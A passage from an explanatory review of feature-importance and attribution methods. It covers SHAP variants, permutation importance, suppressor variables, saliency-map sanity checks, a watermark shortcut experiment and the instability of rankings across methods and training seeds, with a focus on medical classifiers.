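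"Informative" is also ambiguous. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, distinguish two relations between a feature and the outcome:

- Marginal association: someone who knows only this feature can predict the outcome better than someone who knows nothing about the patient.
- Conditional association: someone who knows this feature and all the others can predict the outcome better than someone who knows only the others.

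A feature's importance to the model does not imply that it is informative about the outcome, or vice versa. If the outcome is Y = x₁ and x₂ is a noisy copy of x₁, then x₂ alone predicts Y quite well but adds nothing once x₁ is known. Conversely, if Y is 1 when two fair coin tosses differ and 0 otherwise, knowing one toss leaves the chance of Y = 1 at 50%, but the two together determine Y. Distance and type of patient are related in the same way in the planted pension rule. When all four combinations are equally common, neither feature alone is associated with meeting the condition that combines them.

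Doctors need to know about both kinds of association. Textbook lists of risk factors mostly record marginal associations, but a doctor deciding whether to order another blood test needs to know what it would add to the existing results. According to Ewald and colleagues, no single importance score can measure both.

### What a non-zero score implies

Permutation importance shuffles a feature among all cases, which breaks its links to both the outcome and the other features. Ewald and colleagues show that a feature can therefore get a non-zero score even if it carries no information about the outcome, alone or in combination. In their example, x₁ is a standard normal feature, x₂ is an exact copy of it, and the outcome Y is pure noise with variance 1. The model f = x₁ − x₂ always outputs 0, which is the best possible prediction here, and its mean squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ raises the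 error to 3, so x₁ has a permutation importance of 2. They prove that a non-zero score implies marginal association if the feature is independent of the others among cases with the same outcome. Clinical data seldom meet this condition, since features such as body weight and blood pressure are correlated among both sick and healthy people.

Conditional permutation replaces a patient's value for a feature with one drawn from patients who match on all the other features. If the feature adds no information about the outcome beyond the others, the replacement leaves the joint distribution of features and outcome unchanged, so no model's average error can change. A non-zero score therefore implies, for any model, that the feature is associated with the outcome given the other features. But with forty features hardly any two patients match, so researchers have to use another model to estimate the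 feature's distribution given the others.

Another method is to retrain the model without the feature and compare the errors. A rise in error implies conditional association if both models are the best possible for their features.

SAGE applies the Shapley formula to the model's error instead of its output. The value of a set of features is how much knowing them reduces the error, compared with predicting the average for everyone. A feature's score is its average contribution across all sets of the other features. For the best possible model, a non-zero score therefore implies only that the feature is informative given some set of the others, possibly the empty set.

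Ewald and colleagues got a model similar to the useless one from ordinary training. They simulated 10,000 cases with five features and trained a linear model with pairwise interactions on 70% of them. The features x₁ and x₂ were near-copies of each other and had nothing to do with the outcome. The model explained 99.7% of the variance in the test data, yet it contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. This term has almost no effect as long as the two features agree, but shuffling x₁ adds about 2 · 0.36² = 0.26 to the squared error through this term alone, 25 times the model's total error of 0.0103. Permutation importance therefore marked both features as relevant. It did not mark x₃ as relevant, even though x₃ was associated with the outcome and an expert might have known it as a risk marker, presumably because the model relied on a noisy copy of x₃ instead.

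Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, dispute this reading of permutation importance. They argue that a measure should be judged by its value for the best possible model, which outputs the true average outcome for every combination of features. Such a model ignores any feature that adds nothing to the others, so shuffling that feature can't change the error. A non-zero permutation importance would then imply conditional rather than marginal association with the outcome. Their proof assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, so it doesn't cover the model with the exact copy. They treat a term like 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ as an estimation error that should shrink as the amount of data grows.

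Their experiments support this for fairly large samples. In 5,000 simulated cases with correlated features, permutation importance gave an irrelevant feature a score close to zero, while SAGE gave it a clearly positive one. They found the same for the variable "year" in a dataset of daily bicycle rentals, which Ewald and colleagues had also used. They then added an artificial irrelevant feature to that dataset and found the same again.

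The table combines the results of both papers. For the best possible model, the interpretations of permutation importance and the last version of SAGE come from Reyero Lobo and colleagues and require some standard assumptions about the noise.

| Method | A non-zero score for any model implies | A non-zero score for the best possible model implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation importance | Marginal association, if the feature is independent of the others among cases with the same outcome | Conditional association |
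| Conditional permutation | Conditional association | Conditional association |
| Leaving the feature out and refitting | Neither | Conditional association |
| SAGE, unknown features drawn from similar cases | Neither | Association given some set of the other features |
| SAGE, unknown features drawn from the whole dataset | Neither | Conditional association |

The middle column is safer to use when interpreting a published ranking, because it describes one model trained on limited data, such as the 233 surgical patients studied by Algeffari and colleagues. Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid significance test for permutation importance, and they note that an ordinary t-test gives too many false positives when features are highly correlated.

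### Interventional and observational SHAP values

Interventional SHAP values draw the unknown features from the whole dataset, while observational ones draw them only from cases that resemble the current one. Only observational values can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, demonstrated this on health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. The interventional SHAP value of body mass index was zero, but its observational value wasn't, because body mass index is correlated with features that the model used. A physician might approve of the observational ranking because it includes body mass index, even though the model never received that feature.

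Chen and colleagues argue that each version has its use. When a bank refuses someone a loan, they say, the explanation should be "true to the model", since the bank's model made the decision. They trained a logistic regression on records from a lending site to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each version of SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is unsurprising for a linear model, because setting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly the size of its interventional SHAP value.

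Their example of being "true to the data" is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia cells respond to a drug. A biologist wants to know which genes to test next, and the particular model doesn't matter. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes, picked 40 at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. Then they trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking contained more of the 40 genes than the interventional one at every list length, because it also gave importance to genes that the Lasso had dropped in favour of a correlated gene.

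The phrase "true to the data" overstates what observational SHAP values show, since neither they nor interventional values use the true outcome. Observational values reflect correlations among the features, so they also give credit to features correlated with the model's inputs. If the model is wrong about the disease, this gives credit to more features without correcting the error.

### Suppressors

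A suppressor is the clearest case of a feature that matters to the model but not to the outcome. Suppose a device measures a disease marker z, which is +1 in the sick and −1 in the healthy. The reading also contains a disturbance e, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A second device picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = z + e, x₂ = e.

The best classifier that uses only x₁ calls a patient sick when x₁ is positive, and is right 69% of the time. No classifier that uses only x₂ can be right more than 50% of the time, because e is independent of z. But the classifier f = x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly, so it never makes a mistake.

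Both features average zero, so their interventional SHAP values are x₁ and −x₂. The average of |x₂| is 2 · √(2/π), or about 1.60, and the average of |x₁|, which equals |z + e|, is about 1.79. x₂ therefore ranks close behind x₁, even though only x₁ is related to the disease.

Observational SHAP values don't solve the problem. The expected output is tanh(x₁/4) given only x₁ and 0 given only x₂. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives SHAP values of ½(z + tanh(x₁/4)) for x₁ and ½(z − tanh(x₁/4)) for x₂, with average magnitudes of about 0.60 and 0.40.

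| Measure for f = x₁ − x₂ | x₁ | x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the best classifier with this feature alone | 69% | 50% |
| Mean absolute SHAP value, interventional | 1.79 | 1.60 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value, observational | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Permutation importance, squared loss | 10 | 8 |
| Accuracy lost by leaving the feature out and refitting | 50 points | 31 points |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

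A suppressor can even rank first. If the data contain the reading x₁ in two identical columns and the model uses their average, each column has a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.90, while the suppressor x₂ stays at 1.60.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a more general version of this example, in which the correlation between the two disturbances can vary. Whenever that correlation isn't zero, both kinds of SHAP value, permutation importance, LIME and Integrated Gradients all assign the suppressor some importance. The covariance between a feature and the model's output is among the measures that assign it none. Wilming and colleagues attribute this to the covariance's use of the correlations in the training data.

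The same happens with more features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested attribution methods on linear classifiers trained on small artificial images. The images were designed so that some pixels differed between two classes and others contained only a shared disturbance. Most of the methods couldn't distinguish the two kinds of pixel.

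They also describe how a suppressor could arise in medicine. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a high importance score. A clinician could easily conclude that the disease depends on sex.

### Should a suppressor count as important?

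In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum requirement for attribution methods, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives non-zero importance only to features with a marginal association with the outcome. They consider the property necessary but not sufficient for most intended uses of attribution scores, including checking a model against expert knowledge. In their example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may correct for age, which then gets a high score.

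They expect suppressors to clash with what experts believe, so an expert may reject a model that works correctly. But the opposite error is just as possible in their example. Age is a risk factor for so many diseases that most doctors would see its place near the top of the ranking as agreement with medical knowledge, although age has no relation to the disease in these data.

The obvious reply is that the model does use the suppressor. In the two-device example, shuffling x₂ reduces the accuracy of x₁ − x₂ from 100% to about 64%. A hospital that runs this classifier needs to know that it depends on the second device. A score of zero for x₂ would hide that dependence, which would be dangerous if the device broke. Reyero Lobo and colleagues don't write about this dispute, but their minimum requirement supports the reply, because they want a score to be zero exactly when a feature adds nothing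 to the others. Under that requirement, x₂ counts as important but a noisy copy of a better feature doesn't.

Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that this can help a developer remove unused ones. But they object that "use" is ambiguous. The output of x₁ − x₂ equals z, so it is statistically independent of x₂, even though the classifier uses x₂ to keep the disturbance from affecting that output. Similarly, an applicant's sex might have a high score in a hiring model because the model uses it to remove differences between men and women from some other feature. A regulator who took the score as proof of discrimination could be mistaking this correction for bias.

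The association requirement also has a weakness when features interact. In the two-coin example, neither coin is associated with the outcome by itself, so a method that meets the requirement must give both a score of zero, even though nothing else determines the outcome. If all four combinations in the pension rule were equally common, the method would also have to give zero to distance and type of patient, even though the rule names both. Haufe's group acknowledges in the 2023 papers that its examples are linear and that interacting features need further work.

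The score of 1.60 for x₂ therefore describes the classifier correctly, and premise 1 of the argument from ranking to expert knowledge still holds. But the score doesn't show whether a feature carries information about the disease or only corrects for irrelevant variation in another feature, and experts who recognise a name on the list usually assume it carries information about the disease. A feature's marginal association with the outcome can be checked without any model. Ewald and colleagues recommend testing the data directly, for instance by estimating the mutual information between feature and outcome. If a study reported this next to its SHAP ranking, readers could spot an age effect like the one in the blood pressure example.

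### From the model to the world

Some papers go further and use a ranking to draw conclusions about the disease itself. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) explain when this is legitimate in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*. They separate two activities that researchers often mix up, auditing a model and learning from it. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or norms, while a scientist trusts it and wants to learn something new. Comparing a ranking with a textbook is an audit. Unrealistic inputs, such as pregnant men, may be fine for an audit because they show how the model behaves, but they don't help someone who wants to learn about patients.

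For the scientist, they propose five steps, which they illustrate with school data from Portugal:

1. State the question as a quantity. They ask what mathematics grade to expect from a student with a given grade in Portuguese.
2. Check that the best possible model could answer it, perhaps with additional knowledge of how the features are distributed.
3. Define the calculation. Here it is the average of the model's predictions over students with that Portuguese grade, whose other attributes stay as they are.
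4. Estimate the result from the available data.
5. Estimate how far off it may be, both because the trained model isn't the best possible one and because the data are limited.

The neural network used all the students' attributes and had a mean squared error of 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a linear model that used only the Portuguese grade. The expected mathematics grade depended strongly on the Portuguese grade between 8 and 17 points out of 20. Few students had Portuguese grades outside that range, and the margins of error there were too wide for a firm conclusion. Calculating these margins also requires assuming that the training procedure would find the best model on average over many datasets, which nobody can test.

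Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a model supports scientific inference only if it predicts nearly as well as the features allow and is probed with realistic data. The need for realistic data favours conditional permutation and observational SHAP values over the versions that mix features at random. A large prediction error doesn't by itself disqualify a model, because the features may contain little information about the outcome. For most published rankings, nobody knows how close the model comes to the best possible model.

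Even when all these conditions hold, the method finds only associations, because models trained to predict outcomes from records learn nothing else. The misleading link between asthma and survival in the pneumonia records would have passed all five steps.

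## Whether attribution scores depend on what the model learned

Premise 1, that the scores describe the model, needs an indirect test when the model is a network too large to read. One such test is to destroy what the network has learned and compute the scores again. If the scores stay the same, they did not depend on what the network had learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this with image classifiers, where the scores of all the pixels form a picture called a saliency map. They compared the maps before and after two kinds of damage:

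1. Random weights. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down to the input.
2. Random labels. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, such a network does no better than guessing.

If retraining a network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses leaves its attribution maps unchanged, then those maps never explained how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

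The researchers tested a large network for photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and items of clothing.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result of the checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with the pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients at the last convolutional layer, which give a coarse map | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
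| Guided Grad-CAM | The product of the previous two maps | Failed |
| Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input | The gradient (for Integrated Gradients, averaged along a path) times the pixel's distance from a baseline | Signs changed, but the picture looked much the same |

The mixed result for Integrated Gradients, in the last row, matters most for importance rankings because the method is closely related to SHAP. Once the top layers had random weights, the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero. But the absolute values of the scores, which importance rankings also use, remained correlated, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph.

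A linear model shows why an attribution map can still resemble the input image when the weights are random. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives pixel i the score wᵢxᵢ. In an image of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has xᵢ = 0, so its score is zero whatever the weights are. Random weights therefore produce a noisy picture of the digit, and a viewer may conclude that the model relies on the digit.

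Adebayo and colleagues made the same point with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model or training. Its output still closely resembled the maps from guided backpropagation. An expert who sees the outline of the right object in such a map risks confirmation bias.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) explains mathematically why guided backpropagation fails. The method discards negative contributions on the way back from the output to the pixels, so the remaining contributions come mostly from units whose weights point in roughly the same direction as the input image. The paper proves that in a network with one hidden layer and many random units, these contributions add up to approximately the image itself. The proof also covers a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP),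 which passes the output back through the network and divides it at each layer in proportion to what each unit contributed.

### Objections to the randomisation checks

A trained network and a random one could produce similar saliency maps that are both correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. The trained network uses the digit, and the random network may respond to it too.

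Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network and an untrained one should respond to different parts of a picture. In one task, each picture combined an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the label depended only on the first. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for the untrained one. It therefore passed this check, although it had failed the original one. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but they doubt that the checks can show which method is better.

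A method can also pass a randomization test just because its maps are noisy. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that maps of pure noise do extremely well, because two noise maps hardly ever resemble each other. This favours methods with noisy maps, including the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients in a different test, which blurs parts of the image and checks whether the parts with high scores affect the output most.

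Binder and colleagues also found that randomizing the weights in the upper layers leaves much of a network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized. In one modern network, whose connections partly bypass each layer, the outputs for 1,000 classes after randomizing a layer were still clearly correlated with the original outputs, so a faithful map should not change much.

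SHAP does fairly well on these checks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, produced different scores when the model's weights were randomized. Binder and colleagues also note that Integrated Gradients passes if the scores keep their signs.

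Researchers now mostly treat the checks as a minimum requirement. Sarpong and Commey call them necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses random weights as a "complementary diagnostic tool" for new attribution methods while acknowledging the objections of Binder and colleagues. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the approach to every analysis, recommending that researchers also run it on a randomised network and report a finding only if it differs clearly from the randomised result. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions.

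Such checks are far from universal. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Sanity checks of some kind were less common (38.2%) than comparisons with expert knowledge (44.1%), and almost a quarter of respondents either didn't evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Comparing a saliency map with expert knowledge measures the map's plausibility, and a good edge detector might produce a plausible map without using the model.

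### The watermark experiment

Nobody publishes the importance ranking of a network with random weights. A more practical question is whether the scores differ between two accurate networks that have learned different things. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They put a light, translucent logo in the upper part of some images and made three versions of the dataset:

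- Tied to class: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- Unrelated to class: half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
- Absent: no image had it.

They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five divisions of the data and five random starting points, and tested every network on all three versions.

| Watermark in training | AUC, test watermark tied to class | AUC, test watermark unrelated to class | AUC, no test watermark |
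| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tied to class | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Unrelated to class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had learned a shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. The networks in the second row did equally well in every test. If attribution scores reflect what a network has learned, the watermark should score much higher for the first row than for the second.

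The researchers took 1,440 test images for each division of the data and made two copies of each, one with the watermark and one without. They computed scores with Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (which estimates SHAP values from gradients), two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, an older method related to guided backpropagation. Then they divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by that of all pixels in the image. A ratio of 2 means the watermark's pixels got, on average, twice as much importance as pixels in the image as a whole.

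The table shows this ratio for the watermarked copies, averaged over cats and dogs. The last two rows use no network; one uses an edge filter, and the other uses each pixel's brightness as its score.

| Method | Tied to class in training | Unrelated to class | Absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
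| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Brightness | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The watermark's importance scores were barely higher in networks that relied on it than in networks that had learned to disregard it as a clue. The highest scores came from networks that had never seen a watermark in training. On the copies without the watermark, the same area had ratios between 1.0 and 1.2 for every group.

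Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in these ratios each factor explained (R²). Whether the test image contained the watermark explained 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Among networks trained with watermarks, whether the watermark was tied to class or unrelated to it explained only 2% to 3%. When networks trained without watermarks were included, training explained 8% to 31%, but that doesn't help anyone looking for shortcuts, because the networks with the highest scores were trained without watermarks and so could not have learned this shortcut.

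In a further test, they reversed the brightness scale, so that 0 was the brightest value and 1 the darkest, and trained the networks again. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermarked area now scored lower with the watermark than without it in all three groups. Integrated Gradients gave the same result in the first two groups. This is probably because a bright pixel is far from the zero baseline in the usual encoding but close to it in the reversed one.

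A second experiment, with 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, had a similar result. When the researchers darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles, networks learned to use brightness, and their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on images where brightness was unrelated to class. Yet every method except deconvolution gave more importance to lightness in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of the network's training.

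Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend mainly on how much a structure stands out in the test image and are "largely independent of the actual model". I would draw a narrower conclusion from these data.

The scores didn't distinguish networks that relied on the watermark from networks that didn't, but they could still depend on the network. When the watermark appeared at random in test images, the AUC of the networks trained without it fell from 0.90 to 0.87. The watermark evidently affected these networks' output, so part of its high score may reflect that effect. Networks in the second group may also have used the watermark's pixels as suppressors, to recover the fur underneath.

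The study was also limited to one type of network for each task and to the methods' default settings. It dropped the signs of the scores too, which might have shown that the watermark pushed the output towards "dog" only in the first group. But importance rankings also drop the signs, so this limit doesn't make the study less relevant to them.

### The horse watermark

The experiment bears on one of the best-known successes of attribution methods. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on a classifier that told horses from cars, and the resulting map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than in the other. Many readers took this as proof that LRP can reveal what a model has learned, including unintended shortcuts.

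Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings and found high scores for the watermark both in networks that relied on it and in networks that did not. A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, because the map might have looked similar if the horse classifier had ignored the watermark. The classifier may still have relied on it, and editing the pictures can settle the question. If adding the watermark to a picture of a car changes the answer to "horse", the classifier relies on the watermark.

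Medical images raise the same difficulty. Clark and colleagues mention brain lesions in scans and cancer cells in tissue samples. Brain lesions often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a map that highlights the lesion a radiologist would look at might do so because the lesion is conspicuous.

### From pixels to named features

The result on images doesn't carry over directly to a table of blood values, because the table has no edges and SHAP usually measures each value from the average in the data, not from black. In a linear model, a very unusual glucose value still gets a high score if the model uses glucose at all, much as a bright watermark does. But a ranking averages scores over many patients. If all features are standardised and normally distributed, the ranking depends only on the sizes of the weights, so random weights would give a random ranking.

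If the inputs aren't standardised, their units can determine the ranking. Suppose glucose has a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL and a family-history score has a standard deviation of 0.3. If both weights are drawn at random from the same normal distribution, glucose ranks above family history in 99.4% of the models. The ranking is faithful, because the models' outputs do depend mostly on glucose, and a doctor would approve of it, but the models have learned nothing. Decision trees aren't affected by units, so this can't explain the ranking that Syed and colleagues found for their diabetes classifier.

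Interventional SHAP values are zero for features the model ignores, so a non-zero score, if computed exactly, shows that the output depends on the feature for some inputs. It doesn't show how the output responds to the feature for inputs close to a particular patient's.

### What the scores cannot guarantee

Bilodeau and colleagues posted a theorem on this last question in 2022 and published it in 2024. It applies to methods that have two properties, completeness and linearity, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Completeness means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate effects, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.

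A model with one feature is enough to see the problem. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in the data, and the patient has x = 0. The model is

f(x) = s · x + c · max(0, |x| − 0.2).

Within 0.2 of the patient, the second term is zero, so the output rises with x if s = 1, falls if s = −1 and stays flat if s = 0. With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output minus the average output. The output at x = 0 is 0. Over the data, the first term averages zero and the second averages 0.32c, so the SHAP value is −0.32c.

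The score doesn't depend on s. With c = −3.125 it is 1, whether a small increase in x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The score contains information only about patients far from this one. For Integrated Gradients with the baseline x = −1, the score is s − 0.8c, so for any s, we can again get any score by choosing c. Adding other features to the sum wouldn't help, because linearity keeps this feature's score the same.

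The general theorem fixes a patient, a feature, a baseline and a distance δ, and considers two ways in which the output might respond while the feature stays within δ of the patient's value. Someone looks at the scores and guesses which of the two is true. Let specificity be the guaranteed probability of a correct guess for models of the first kind, and sensitivity the same for models of the second kind. For any rule of guessing,

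specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss, which ignores the scores, already reaches 1. The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature varies continuously around the patient's value, and the baseline includes values farther away than δ.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either response near the patient with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

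The theorem as stated doesn't cover ensembles of decision trees, because their outputs form steps instead of sloping lines, but one can build similar examples from steps.

The theorem covers the worst case among all models in the class, so it doesn't imply that SHAP is wrong half the time for any particular network. It also doesn't apply to every attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, which is not complete, reveals whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is therefore too broad when it summarises the theorem as showing that "no attribution method satisfies intuitive desiderata across broad model classes".

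They also tested trained networks, which might be easier to explain than the worst case. On each of five tables of data, including credit applications and measurements of wine, they trained ten small networks and picked 20 cases. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell and whether it changed a lot. Predictions of these results from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were little better than guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but on three sets of images every method was close to guessing.

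These experiments are more relevant to medical tables than the watermark study, but they concerned small changes to single cases. An importance ranking is instead used to claim that the output depends heavily on glucose across all patients, and SHAP's comparison with the average patient suits that claim better. The results are mainly evidence against using one patient's SHAP values to predict what would happen if a blood value changed.

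For that purpose, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature, running the model again and looking at the output. In the example above, a single run at x = 0.1 returns 0.1 · s, which reveals the direction. They prove that if there is a limit to how fast the output can change, enough runs at random values will detect a dependence with probability arbitrarily close to 1, without false alarms. For ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small effect more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

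Clark and colleagues in effect did this when they tested their networks on images with different watermarks. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79, revealing the shortcut that the attribution scores had not singled out. But they knew what to test for because they had added the watermark themselves.

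## Rankings that change with the method, the training run or the model

Even a ranking that describes a classifier faithfully comes from applying one scoring method to one trained model. Premise 2 is that another method, another training run or another equally accurate model would rank mostly the same features highest. Syed and colleagues tested this premise only for changes in the training data, and found an average Kendall's τ of 0.92.

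Kendall's τ compares two rankings pair by pair. With C for the number of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D for the number they put in opposite orders,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

The coefficient τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exact opposites and about 0 for unrelated ones. Five features form ten pairs, and swapping two neighbours reverses one of them, which lowers τ from 1 to 0.8. An average of 0.92 therefore means about four reversed pairs in every ten comparisons between rankings.

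A swap at the bottom of the list lowers τ as much as a swap at the top. Top-k overlap is the number of features that appear among the first k in both rankings, divided by k, so swaps below the first k do not affect it. If one ranking begins with glucose, body mass index and family history, and another with glucose, age and body mass index, the top-1 overlap is 1 and the top-3 overlap is 2/3.

### Another method on the same model

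Software engineers met this problem early. They train classifiers to predict which parts of a program contain bugs, and use importance rankings to decide what makes code error-prone. In *The impact of feature importance methods on the interpretation of defect classifiers*, Rajbahadur, Wang and colleagues found that only 4 of 29 earlier studies gave a reason for their choice of ranking method. They cite two teams that used logistic regression to test whether metrics from social network analysis predict bugs. One team tested the model's coefficients and found a strong relationship, while the other used a different importance method and found a negligible one. The two papers don't show whether the data or the methods caused the disagreement.

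One study compared the rankings from eight feature-importance methods on 18 datasets and six kinds of classifier, measuring agreement with Kendall's τ and the overlap of the top one and top three features. Two of the methods, SHAP and permutation importance, work for any classifier, and their rankings agreed strongly with each other, including on the top features. The other six use the internals of a particular kind of classifier, as impurity importance does for trees. Their rankings often differed from those of SHAP and permutation importance, and for two of five classifiers even the top feature differed.

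The six internal methods also disagreed widely with each other, but that comparison changes both the classifier and the method, so it can't separate their effects. Rajbahadur and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to interactions between features. When they used a simple selection procedure to remove features, the internal methods agreed much better with SHAP and permutation importance, but only slightly better with each other.

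Different versions of SHAP can also rank features differently. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions on five datasets about credit, income, fraud and maternal health. The interventional version ranked features much like a variant that draws each unknown feature separately. The observational version, which accounts for correlations between features, produced different rankings from both. A version that sets unknown features to zero also ranked features differently from those that draw the unknown values from the data.

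Some of this disagreement may come from approximation. To compute all eight versions in the same way, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the SHAP values and checked the estimates against a slower calculation. The top feature matched in 90% of cases for the zero version, but in only 63% for the observational version. The researchers attribute the differences between versions to their definitions, but errors as frequent as the observational version's would cause some disagreement even if the definitions gave identical rankings.

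They also had 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, review 3,735 cases with or without explanations. No version of the explanations reliably made decisions more accurate, but the observational version and two others made the reviewers more confident. An expert's confidence is therefore a poor basis for choosing between two conflicting rankings.

### Another training run

Most training procedures involve chance. A neural network starts from random weights, and many tree-based methods grow each tree on a random sample of the cases. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and researchers usually report results for one seed.

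Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured how much the seed affects feature rankings on a well-known breast cancer dataset, which has 569 cases and 30 features describing the size and shape of cell nuclei. They trained 50 models with XGBoost, a program for gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. For each of the 435 pairs of features, they computed the flip rate, which is the share of model pairs that rank the two features in opposite orders. A flip rate of 50% means the order is random.

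| What changed between runs | Feature pairs with a flip rate above 10% |
| --- | --- |
| XGBoost: seed and test cases | 162 (37%) |
| XGBoost: seed only | 102 (23%) |
| Neural network: retrained 20 times | 380 (87%) |
| Neural network: only the random sample used to estimate SHAP values | 47 (11%) |

The first two rows show that part of the instability in XGBoost came from scoring the models on different patients. The last row shows that errors in estimating SHAP values account for little of the instability in neural networks. Permutation importance was less stable than SHAP in a separate comparison on the same data, where 91% of its pairs had a flip rate above 10%, compared with 41% for SHAP.

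The features "worst perimeter" and "worst area", which measure the largest nuclei in a sample, have a correlation of 0.98. Their flip rate was 48%, so when a paper ranks one above the other, the order is close to random.

Fixing the seed makes a ranking repeatable, but the ranking can still change with the training data. With all random sampling switched off, XGBoost returns the same ranking every time it is trained on the same data. But when Caraker and colleagues kept the seed fixed and trained on different random 80% samples of the rows, 45 pairs still had flip rates above 10%. A second hospital with similar patients could also get a different ranking, because it would train on different rows.

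Explanations of single cases can change too. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, a lender rejected 6,602 loan applicants. For 43% of them, the top reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

### Why near copies compete for credit

When two features carry almost the same information, a model can use either. In gradient boosting, the first tree uses whichever feature fits its random sample slightly better. That feature explains most of the information they share, so using the other improves later trees less.

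Caraker and colleagues estimate the size of this head start. If two standardised features have a correlation of ρ, the part of the second that the first doesn't already contain has a variance of 1 − ρ². They assume that the two features then compete for each tree with strengths of 1 and 1 − ρ². Out of T trees,

first feature: T / (2 − ρ²), second feature: (1 − ρ²) · T / (2 − ρ²).

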